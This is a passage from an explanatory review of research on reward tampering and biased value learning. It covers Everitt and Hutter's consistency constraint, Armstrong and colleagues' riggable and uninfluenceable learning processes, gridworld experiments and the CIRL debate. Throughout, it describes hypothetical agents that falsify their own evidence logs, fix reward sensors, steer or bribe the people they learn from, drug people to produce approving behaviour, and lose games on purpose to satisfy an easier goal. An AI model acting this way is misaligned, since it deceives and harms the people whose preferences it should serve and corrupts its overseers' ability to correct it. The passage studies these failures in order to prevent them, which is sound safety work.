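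$$\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s) = r \quad\text{and therefore}\quad V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$$

The right-hand side is the expected observed reward, which is exactly what a reward maximiser tries to increase.

This works only if at least one hypothesis allows the observed reward. In the example, a reward maximiser could score 1 by fixing the sensor at 1 and keeping the position neutral. The value learner would score 0 for the same choice, because both utility functions give a neutral position 0 whatever the sensor reads. It also has to lose the game, so that a reward of 1 fits one of its hypotheses. In this case, learning values makes the agent do more damage than maximising reward would.

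### From rewards to observed behaviour

Everitt and Hutter extend the model to IRL by making the signal $r$ an action the agent sees the principal take, instead of a reward. $C(r\mid s,u)$ is then the probability that a principal with utility function $u$ would take that action in state $s$. In apprenticeship learning, where the agent asks what it should do, $r$ is the action the principal recommends.

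The photo assistant can show how tampering works in IRL. Suppose it learns from a log of what its owner does in the photo program. Owners who want sorting open the timeline on 80% of days, and owners who want captions open it on 20%. If the assistant reads an unaltered log, half the time it sees that the owner opened the timeline, becomes 80% sure that the owner wants sorting, and expects to score 8. The other half of the time, it becomes 80% sure that the owner wants captions and expects to score 3.2. Its average expected score is 5.6.

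If the assistant instead writes a false timeline entry in the log and then believes it, it expects to score 8 every time. The work is still worth only 5 by its original beliefs, which is less than if it had read the honest log. One observed action is weaker evidence than one reward in the chess example, where a single reading was conclusive, but the assistant can add more entries. A false entry for a second day would raise its expected score to about 9.4.

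The one-line proof doesn't apply here because an action, such as opening the timeline, isn't itself a utility. An IRL agent therefore gains by making the principal appear to do whatever is the best evidence for an easy goal, rather than by maximising a reward signal.

An agent can bend the evidence without touching its sensors. In a 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils. It asks its supervisor a question worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "paper clips", and its reward predictor treats the answer as the supervisor's real preference. A better predictor would account for the fact that the supervisor would have given that answer whatever they wanted. An agent could also change the person it is learning from, for instance by giving them heroin and treating their new craving as evidence of what they want.

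*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "feedback tampering" for influencing how people train or update the reward function. In one hypothetical case, an agent should be learning whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds it can get more reward by changing its reward function and avoiding correction. The example grid contains three rocks and one diamond, so if each object is worth one point, more points are available for rocks.

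### Allowing only consistent actions

Everitt and Hutter's 2016 repair uses the disagreement between the two sets of beliefs. Designers first make sure that $B$ and $C$ give every reward the same probability whenever the sensors are intact. The agent may then take an action only if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ the action might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)$$

Everitt and Hutter call such actions consistency preserving. Honest actions always qualify. Losing at chess with the sensor fixed at 1 does not, because $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives it only 1/3, the probability that the principal wants the agent to lose. The designers only need to read off these two probabilities. They don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or work out which part of the agent's internal state represents its sensors.

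For any permitted action, the agent's average belief after observing the reward equals its belief beforehand:

$$\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s) = \sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,C(r\mid s) = C(u)$$

The first step uses the consistency condition, and the second holds because $C$ follows Bayes' rule. The result is a form of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look for milk in a fridge gives no evidence about whether there is any, although seeing it does. A deluded agent looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

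Substituting this result into the agent's value formula gives their main theorem:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent has nothing to gain by altering it. In the chess example, keeping the position neutral is worth 0. Losing with the sensor intact is worth

$$\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$$

and losing with the sensor fixed at 1 is no longer an option. The agent keeps the position neutral, as the principal would want.

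Everitt and Hutter keep the original scoring rule and restrict the agent's actions, rather than building an agent that maximises the last formula directly. If $C(u)$ never changed, such an agent would never learn. If $C(u)$ changed after each observation, the agent would have a reason to protect its present goal, in the extreme case by removing its own ability to learn.

They expect the constraint to work for IRL too, but leave the proof to later work. The constraint does stop the photo assistant from falsifying its log. With an honest log, $B$ and $C$ both assign a probability of 1/2 to an entry for the timeline. If the assistant writes the entry itself, $B$ assigns it a probability of 1, while $C$ still assigns it 1/2.

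Everitt and Hutter also tested the constraint in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four reward signals: accurate, reversed in sign, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3. Rewards ranged from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go straight to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that fixed the signal at 3. The constrained agent inferred an accurate prior over utility functions from two states known to be free of delusion, then chose among the permitted actions. Under most settings, the constraint permitted only states with accurate signals.

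This confirms that the calculations work when the theorem's conditions hold. It is weaker evidence about whether those conditions would hold in practice, because Everitt and Hutter built $B$ from a known prior over the same ten utility functions.

### Where the repair may fail

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter give a version for longer sequences, which permits a plan only if the reward predictor's expected future belief in each reward function equals its present belief. They worry that sometimes no plan will pass. Suppose the photo assistant knows from experience that its owner opens the timeline every Friday, but its rule for learning values doesn't take this into account. On Thursday, the assistant can predict that reading Friday's log will make sorting seem more likely. Under the test, it then can't read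 the log, even though it doesn't intend to alter anything.

The designers also need some states in which they know the sensors are accurate. They could get these by running the agent in conditions where they are sure it isn't deluding itself. They then use the states to find a prior $C(u)$ that agrees with $B$, by solving a set of equations, one for each pair of state and possible reward. Everitt and Hutter calculate that the number of states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of rewards, so ten functions and seven rewards require at least two states. More may be necessary, because several functions often give a state the same utility. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works if no prior fits exactly or if there are infinitely many candidate functions.

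Some utility functions may also value the delusion itself. For example, one candidate might assign each state whatever value the reward sensor reports. This function fits every reading, accurate or not, so observed rewards can never rule it out. The theorem removes the incentive to shift beliefs towards a function that is easy to satisfy, but an agent that already gave this one enough weight could still want to tamper with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the function's prior probability may be too small to matter.

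A permitted action can also delude the agent by accident. Everitt and Hutter mention two kinds of tampering that can pass the test in the chess example: fixing the sensor at 0, and swapping 1 and −1. By their definition, with priors of 2/3 and 1/3, both pass only if the position stays neutral, because the inner reward is then 0 and neither changes it. If the two functions were equally likely, swapping the signs would also pass after a loss, because the agent would expect 1 and −1 with equal probability either way. It would then learn the opposite of what the principal wanted. The agent has no incentive to do this, and Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors stay accurate unless an agent deliberately tampers with them.

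Sensors can also fail without any such intention. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. They prove that an agent can then do very badly even if it treats rewards as evidence rather than as the goal. In their worst case, with $n$ states that might give false readings, the agent's average loss per step approaches $1-1/n$ on a scale from 0 to 1, even when only two states are corrupt. The agent eventually settles in the state whose reading looks best and cannot discover that the reading is false.

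Everitt and colleagues construct a similar case for an agent that learns from a person's actions. The agent can go to either of two states, or let the person try to influence where they go. In the second state, the agent always sees the person act as if they want to stay, yet they leave half the time. One explanation is that the person wants to stay but succeeds only half the time. The other is that they want to leave and succeed half the time, but a fault makes the agent misread their action. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent thinks a fault is less likely, it concludes that the person prefers the second state and keeps them there permanently, which is the worst possible result if the person wanted to leave. Everitt and colleagues note that they needed a much more elaborate example to produce this failure than the equivalent one for a reward maximiser, so agents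 that learn from behaviour may be less vulnerable.

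## Which learning processes can be pushed, and what does pushing cost?

Everitt and Hutter's constraint removes the actions an agent could use to shift its own beliefs. A designer can also examine the learning rule to see whether any action could shift it in a predictable direction. Armstrong and colleagues do this in their 2020 paper, where they define two properties a learning process can have and prove what may go wrong when an agent's learning process lacks them.

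### What counts as a learning process

In their framework, an environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation, given everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior $\xi$ over the possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. A learning process $\rho$, as before, can be any rule that turns a complete history $h$ into probabilities over reward functions, written $P(R\mid h,\rho)$.

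This definition is very broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduces the paper, gives the example of a coin tossed and left on a rock. An agent has to judge which side will be showing in two hours, and it may visit the coin in one hour. It can start at 50% for heads and then go by the side it last saw, which looks like ordinary learning. But the agent can also turn the coin over during its visit, and so set the probability of heads to 1 or 0. If the coin determined which reward function the agent should follow, the agent would be choosing its own goal.

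Some careful-looking procedures have the same flaw. In another example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, an agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Its instructions are to investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose it is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to bring about. It does best to stop investigating at 98%, or to force the guard to change the answer before it investigates further. An agent that immediately asks a random guard and accepts the answer can't steer the result this way, but it will ask the liar half the time, so a learning process can be safe from steering and still be unreliable.

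### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

At the end of a history, the agent may still be unsure which reward function is right. Armstrong (2020), in *Probabilities, weights, sums*, points out that an agent with nothing more to learn about its goal can treat the probabilities as weights. Giving $R_1$ and $R_2$ a 50% chance each leads to the same choices as being certain of the single function $0.5R_1+0.5R_2$. Each complete history therefore has an expected reward function,

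$$\bar R_h=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

and the value of a policy, as before, is the average score that each history gets from its own expected reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if, after any partial history $h_m$, the average

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,\bar R_h$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. In other words, nothing the agent does next can change the reward function it will end up with on average. This is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, so it still allows large changes that the agent can't predict. A process that fails the test is riggable.

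A process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every reward function and history

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

Here, the environment fixes which reward function is right, or at least how likely each one is to be right, before the agent acts. The agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in, so it learns about values by learning facts about its environment.

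Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, because in an uninfluenceable process the probabilities of the reward functions are only a weighted sum of the agent's beliefs about its environment.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that unriggable and uninfluenceable learning processes differ in the same way as average and individual treatment effects in statistics. A drug that helps half of all patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, even though it affects every patient. On Carey's reading, an agent with an unriggable process likewise has no average effect on its reward function but can still affect it in individual cases, which an uninfluenceable process rules out.

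### Banker or doctor?

The child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor can illustrate all three kinds of process. In the simplest version, the child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. There are four possible environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give ("banker" or "doctor") and the second is the answer the father would give.

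The child ends up as a banker with probability $P(BB)+P(BD)$ after asking the mother, and $P(BB)+P(DB)$ after asking the father. The process is therefore unriggable exactly when BD and DB are equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues consider three priors:

| Child's prior | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, 1/2 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
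| All four, 1/4 each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

When the parents are sure to agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can discover it from either of them.

When all four environments are equally likely, the child can't favour banking by choosing which parent to ask, but the environment doesn't determine which career is right. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of banking, although the environment is equally likely to be BB or BD. If the environment determined the right career, banking would therefore have to be right in both. If the father says "doctor", the child becomes certain of medicine, although the environment is equally likely to be BD or DD, so medicine would have to be right in both. But banking and medicine can't each be the one right career in BD.

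When the child is certain of BD, it already knows both parents' answers and has nothing to learn, so it can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Most priors fall between these cases. If BD has probability 0.3, DB has 0.1, and BB and DD have 0.3 each, the child becomes a banker with probability 0.6 after asking the mother and 0.4 after asking the father. The expected reward is 6.4 for asking the mother and 4.6 for asking the father. The difference of 1.8 is the 0.2 shift in probability times the difference of 9 between the two rewards.

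A process that is unriggable but influenceable is also fragile, because it relies on BD and DB being equally likely. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a later forum post, considers a case in which the child finds one of the parents' diaries. Suppose all four environments are equally likely and the mother's diary reveals that she would say "banker". This rules out DB and DD, so asking her is now worth 10, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. If the diary reveals that she would say "doctor", the child can ask the father instead and expect 5.5. Reading the diary first therefore raises the child's expected score from 5.5 to 7.75, and its chance of becoming a banker from 1/2 to 3/4. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would reveal both parents' answers, and the child would gain nothing by switching parents.

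### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can sometimes exploit an unriggable process without any new information. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side and its reward function. If heads, the agent plays White and its reward function gives 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. If tails, it plays Black and has the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions while leaving the sides as they are.

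The process is unriggable, because the agent has a 50% chance of wanting White to win whether or not it makes the swap. But after a swap, the agent always wants its opponent to win. Suppose it normally wins half its games and there are no draws. Playing to win is worth 0.5, while playing to lose is worth nearly 1, because it is easy to lose a chess game on purpose. The agent therefore makes the swap and plays to lose.

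The test misses this because it averages over heads and tails. The swap doesn't change how often the agent has each goal, but it changes which goal follows from heads and which from tails. The adviser's remark in Cake or Death likewise left the average probability of each goal unchanged but linked the moral option to the hard one. The chess agent would fail Armstrong's stronger condition, which must hold given any fact. Given that the coin lands heads, the probability that White's win is the goal is 1 without the swap and 0 with it.

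Rohin Shah, discussing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, gives the more everyday example of a student, Sandra, who has to find out her project deadlines from a teacher, Trisha. Sandra might manipulate Trisha into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. This would make Sandra's work much easier, even though the overall mix of early and late deadlines could stay the same.

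Researchers use these terms differently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which deals with people whose preferences may change over time, defines a reward as uninfluenceable if no policy changes the probabilities of how the reward function will evolve, compared with doing nothing. Under this definition, the agent's reward in the chess game would be uninfluenceable, because each goal has a probability of 1/2 with or without the swap. Armstrong and colleagues would call it influenceable.

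### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for every observation and the same expected reward function after every history. A policy's value depends only on these probabilities and expected reward functions, so the same policies are optimal under both processes.

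Building the uninfluenceable process requires assigning a reward function to each environment so that the averages are correct for every history. The average over environments can't depend on the agent's policy, so this is impossible if two policies lead to different expected reward functions, which never happens in an unriggable process. The reward functions can also usually be chosen in many ways, because a deterministic environment specifies a response to every action the agent might take, so the full set of such environments is larger than the set of histories in most situations.

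The resulting reward functions can be strange. When all four environments are equally likely in the career example, one solution assigns $2R_B$ to BB, $2R_D$ to DD, and zero to BD and DB, where $R_B$ is the banker's reward function and $R_D$ the doctor's. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and the average is

$$\tfrac12(2R_B)+\tfrac12(0)=R_B$$

which is what the original process gives. But this means that banking counts double if the parents agree on it, and that nothing matters at all if they disagree.

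*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* offers a more natural equivalent, in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career. The ghost waits to see which parent the child asks, then possesses that parent and gives its own answer. All four histories have the same probabilities as before, but the ghost's opinion is now the only fact to learn.

Some equivalents need environments that could never exist. Suppose both parents write down their answers before the child chooses a parent, and the child later sees both answers. The child then knows exactly which environment it was in, and in BD the right career still depends on which parent it chose. The theorem applies even here, but only if the set of environments also includes twelve impossible ones, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

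The theorem doesn't make the chess agent safer. In one possible uninfluenceable equivalent, a hidden fact has already settled whether White or Black should win, and each is equally likely. If the agent does nothing, it will play the side that should win, and if it makes the "swap", it will play the other side. Every history has the same probability as before and leads to the same reward function, so the agent still makes the swap and throws the game. On this account, though, it is simply planning well, because it has kept its goal and picked the side from which that goal is easy to achieve.

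The agent can't tell from its observations which of the two accounts is correct. Armstrong and colleagues note that whether a learning process is riggable can't be inferred from the combined reward the agent maximises, so they judge the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour. Whether the chess agent is cheating depends on what its designers meant the coin toss to decide.

### Losing under every hypothesis

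Steering can lead an agent to make choices that are worse whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions:

| Choice | Banker's reward function | Doctor's reward function | Function the child learns | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
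| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father gives 1 more reward than asking the mother under either reward function. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. It would ask her as long as the penalty for doing so was below 9. Under the intermediate prior, where asking the mother raises the chance of banking from 40% to 60%, it would accept any penalty below 1.8.

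Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy sacrifices reward to another if every possible outcome of the first scores lower than every possible outcome of the second, under every reward function the agent might learn. In Shah's version, Sandra should start her project today under any fixed deadline, but she spends the day persuading Trisha to set a later one.

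Shah gives an example in a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. An agent can give a person heroin, or ask first whether they want to try it. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving the drug and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a reward function that assigns −1 to giving the drug and 1 to asking. Asking is better by 2 under both functions, but the agent scores each action with the function it would learn from that action, so it compares 5 with 1 and gives the drug. Shah finds it odd that the agent knows in advance how each action will change its reward function.

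An agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it chooses the policy it rates highest. Its choice of policy doesn't change its expected reward function, so a policy that scores lower than another under every candidate function also scores lower on average, and the agent rejects it.

Whether an agent with a riggable process makes such a sacrifice depends on its reward functions. Without the penalty, the child loses nothing by asking the mother, since each reward function gives the same score for asking either parent. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the learning rule and replaces the reward functions, for example by rescaling one of them.

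The proof constructs a relabelling of the reward functions. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions must lead to different expected reward functions. In the career example, asking the mother leads to the banker's function and asking the father leads to the doctor's. The proof replaces the banker's function with one that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the doctor's with one that gives −1 and 0 for the same actions. Asking the father is now better by 1 under both functions. The child still asks the mother, because it expects to score 1 by the function it would learn from her and 0 by the one it would learn from the father.

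The relabelled rewards are chosen to expose the flaw, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how often real agents would waste effort this way. The theorem matters most to designers who don't know in advance which reward functions their agent will be choosing between. They can't assume the rewards will be harmless, and only unriggable learning processes avoid the problem for every set of rewards.

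### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example in the grid world where the money and the stethoscope are each one step from the start. The father stands one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. The agent asks a parent by entering their square, and accepts the first answer it gets. If it asks neither, it gives each career a probability of 1/2, even when it could predict what the parents would say.

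The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward follows from each action in each state. Each of the 36 states combined one of twelve squares with one of three beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). The agents explored by acting at random 10% of the time, and the experimenters repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

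They compared this standard agent with a second agent whose learning process was uninfluenceable, because it defined the right career as whatever the mother would say if asked. They also used this definition to work out each agent's true score. The results for the best policies were:

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Score by its learned goal | True score | True score of the comparison agent |
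|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the mother always says "banker", so asking her is pointless. The comparison agent goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. The standard agent first walks to the mother and back, because it doesn't count banking as its goal until it has heard her say so. The detour takes four extra steps and loses 0.4 under either reward function, so this is also an example of sacrificing reward with certainty.

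When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking either of them. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would score only 0.7. Without an answer, the agent gives half its weight to each career, so it values the money at 5 and expects to score 4.9 after losing 0.1 for the one step to reach it. By the mother's standard, the money is worth nothing and the agent scores -0.1. The comparison agent goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

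These two results match the behaviours Armstrong described in Cake or Death, where the agent is either too eager to ask or refuses to ask. The process is riggable in both cases because hearing an answer changes the expected reward function in a way the agent can predict.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable, and the agent shows no preference for the easier career. It does prefer the nearer parent, because asking the father takes three steps and asking the mother takes five, which saves it 0.2. By the mother's standard, the agent averages 5.2 when the parents agree. They disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

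An agent that took the money without asking anyone would have a true average of 4.9, because the mother says "banker" half the time. The standard agent ends up much worse off by asking than it would by not asking. This result depends on the experimenters' decision to count only the mother's answer. If the child were supposed to follow whichever parent it asked, going to the nearer one would be sensible.

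Anyone could calculate these scores by hand from the rewards and distances, so the experiments mainly test whether a simple algorithm will find the policies that exploit the learning rule. Q-learning does find them, although it learns slowly when all four combinations are equally likely. The agent avoids its parents because its estimates for the squares leading to them are lower, and it does this without modelling their minds or representing manipulation. So a simple agent can exploit a flawed learning rule, at least when the exploit takes only a few steps and the agent can practise it many times.

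The experiments provide much less evidence about how common such flaws are. The experimenters wrote a rule that ignores everything except a spoken answer, made one career worth ten times as much as the other, and used parents whose answers never change within an episode. Armstrong and colleagues suggest trying learning methods on common benchmark problems to see how general the difficulties are.

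Shah argues that an imperfect learning rule is enough to cause this problem. Suppose Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot infers that she likes whichever fruit it sees her eat. Apples are easier for the robot to grasp because they are rigid. The robot learns to throw away the bananas so that Alice eats an apple and it can conclude that she likes apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot has tampered with the evidence. Shah thinks this kind of tampering could happen in most of the reward-learning set-ups in use in 2020 if the optimiser were powerful enough, though this is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

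### What the definitions leave out

Koen Holtman, who also works on mathematical models of AI safety, praised the aims of the research in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, but thought its mathematical approach was most likely a dead end. Holtman's main objection is that an agent can have an uninfluenceable learning process and still manipulate people. Suppose the process always settles on the same reward function, which measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that function, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile, for instance by injecting them with a drug.

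Nobody replied to Holtman in that thread. The post partly answers the objection, because it separates how an agent learns from what it learns, and puts the first question before the second. An agent that drugs its teacher to produce smiles is exploiting a badly chosen objective, which is reward hacking, and the definitions were not meant to prevent that. Holtman's example is still a useful warning that "uninfluenceable" describes the agent's goal, and that having such a goal does not protect the person the agent is learning from.

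Holtman also worries about an agent whose learning process is uninfluenceable only because of what it believes. If people's answers can in fact be influenced, an agent whose prior rules this out must be making strange assumptions about the world, and might behave unsafely or very inefficiently as a result. Holtman tried and failed to find a toy example that would make this clear, but the chess agent may come close. Its learning process becomes uninfluenceable if we suppose that a hidden fact settled the goal in advance, and the agent then loses the game on purpose with no sign that anything is wrong.

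Holtman would instead look first for ways to arrange the agent's environment that remove the incentive, and would change the agent's beliefs only as a fallback. In the comment, Holtman recommends causal models that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the agent's environment. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) develops a related approach.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the people who make the changes. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance. Even in the career example, they would have to define "parent" and "asking" precisely enough that the agent couldn't satisfy the definitions in unintended ways. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether an "almost unriggable"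 process could be easier to specify and to correct later.

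## Does the bias vanish if the agent treats values as a fixed unknown fact?

An agent can't rig an uninfluenceable learning process, in which the right objective depends only on facts outside its control. Some researchers think any sensibly designed value learner already has such a process. In their view, a designer should treat what a person wants as a fact settled before the agent first acts, and the agent should learn it by Bayes' rule, like any other fact. The agent would then have no more reason to steer its beliefs about the person than its beliefs about the weather.

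### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which many researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ describing what the person wants. Before play begins, $\theta$ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. The robot never observes the reward either, as *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* points out. It can only calculate what the reward would be for each possible $\theta$.

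The players choose a policy for the person, $\pi^H$, and one for the robot, $\pi^R$. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write the quantity that the two policies should maximise as

$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb{E}_{(s_0,\theta)\sim P_0}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution over starting states and values of $\theta$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two players' actions at step $t$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

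Earlier, a value learner scored each policy by the reward function it would have learned by the end. If the agent learns by Bayes' rule, and uses the same probabilities to predict what will happen, we can rearrange that score:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,R_\theta(h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\theta)\,R_\theta(h)$$

Both sides add up the reward for every combination of history and $\theta$, weighted by the probability of that combination. On the right, each hypothesis has the weight $P(\theta)$, which no policy can change. Searching old messages therefore no longer raises the photo assistant's score, so it asks its owner instead.

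Assistance games may have other advantages. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that an assistant in such a game can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward-learning algorithms can.

### The argument that a Bayesian has no reason to steer

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that agents in assistance games have the same weakness as other value learners. If the agent can predict and manipulate people, it can force a person to confirm, by words or actions, that a very easy-to-maximise reward function is the right one. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor disagreed in the comments.

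Christiano considers an agent that learns what a person wants from what they say. The designer specifies how the person's words depend on what they want, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the wants from the words. Suppose the designer assumes, quite wrongly, that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does, and that the agent could easily get someone to say it. If the agent takes those words as evidence, it must have failed to recognise its own effect on them. But then it doesn't expect its actions to change what the person says, so it has no reason to manipulate them. Christiano could not construct any Bayesian agent that would manipulate the person.

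Christiano allowed two exceptions, though he thought designers would choose neither. They could write down directly how the agent should update on each observation, instead of modelling where the observations come from. Or they could use a model in which the agent's actions affect the person's values.

Armstrong offered a version of the sandwich drone as a counterexample. The drone's goal is to deliver wherever the customer says, if asked, and flying to the customer's workplace uses more energy than flying to their home. The drone therefore has a reason to make the customer say "home". Christiano replied that this setup is odd because it makes the customer's words part of the definition of the goal. In a more natural model, the customer already has a preference and their words are evidence of it.

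In Taylor's numerical example, there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Receiving it is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The agent decides whether to give the person heroin, and then the person says whether they like it. The agent believes that this report has an 80% chance of being right whatever the agent does.

Giving the drug is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, so the agent withholds it. The agent expects to learn the same amount whether or not it gives the drug. A report of liking heroin would raise its probability that the person likes heroin from 40% to about 73%, and a report of disliking it would lower that probability to about 14%. The agent expects these reports with probabilities of 44% and 56%, so its average belief stays at 40%.

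The agent's model is wrong, since someone who has just received heroin will probably ask for more. But this error gives the agent no reason to inject the person, because it expects their report to be equally honest after an injection.

Taylor then tried to reconstruct an agent that would behave as Armstrong feared, and found that it would need two models. One, $P$, correctly predicts that the person will say they like heroin after receiving it. The other, $Q$, is the faulty model above, which the agent uses to interpret what the person says. If $P$ assigns probability 1 to a favourable report, the agent expects to become 73% sure that the person likes heroin, so it values giving the drug at about 2.3, while withholding it is still worth 0. The agent would give the drug whenever $P$ assigned a favourable report a probability above about 61%.

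Taylor thought this design looked very strange and knew of nobody who had advocated it as a good way to learn human values. But it has the same structure as Everitt and Hutter's chess agent, with $P$ in place of $B$ and $Q$ in place of $C$. An agent with a single model automatically meets their condition that the two sets of beliefs agree.

Rohin Shah later made a similar argument about training. Suppose designers fix an "estimator", a rule that turns the agent's actions and their results into probabilities over reward functions. They then train a "controller" to choose actions that score well according to the estimator. The controller will tend to choose actions that make the estimator settle on a reward function that is easy to maximise. Shah argued that this can happen only if the estimator is badly calibrated or the controller has information that the estimator lacks. In an assistance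 game, designers instead train the system to maximise expected reward under the prior, which is roughly like training both parts together. When the system is optimal, the controller has no extra information that it could use to skew the estimator's output.

The argument therefore applies only to an agent that uses the same model to predict people and to interpret them. It doesn't cover a policy trained against a frozen reward model, because the policy can learn things about people that the reward model doesn't account for.

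### Armstrong's reply: who writes the update rule?

Armstrong agrees that an agent can't rig its learning if its prior and updates concern something it truly can't influence, but warns that many designs only appear to meet this condition. For example, an agent might start at 50-50 between cake and death and then update according to what the programmer says. The agent can rig this process by controlling what the programmer says, even though the process sounds like a prior and a Bayesian update.

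The biased agent lacks a likelihood, which is the chance that the programmer would give each answer if each hypothesis were true. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be the right goal, and the agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also bribe the programmer to say "death". If it accepts every answer as final, asking honestly has an expected value of 2 and bribing has an expected value of 3. A Bayesian agent would take into account that a bribed programmer says "death" whichever goal is right, so the answer would leave the probabilities at 50-50 and the bribe's expected value would be only 1.5.

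This works because the agent knows what a bribed answer means. A designer would need to supply similar knowledge about threats, flattery, leading questions and everything else that affects what people say. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior is little use by itself and that deciding how to update it is almost the entire problem.

Armstrong gives the example of someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, says how much they enjoyed it, recommends it to friends and comes back for more. This is good evidence that they like it. But if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes does the cooking, the same behaviour is very weak evidence. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that an agent can't separate what people want from how they reason by observing behaviour alone, so it can't learn how to treat these cases that way.

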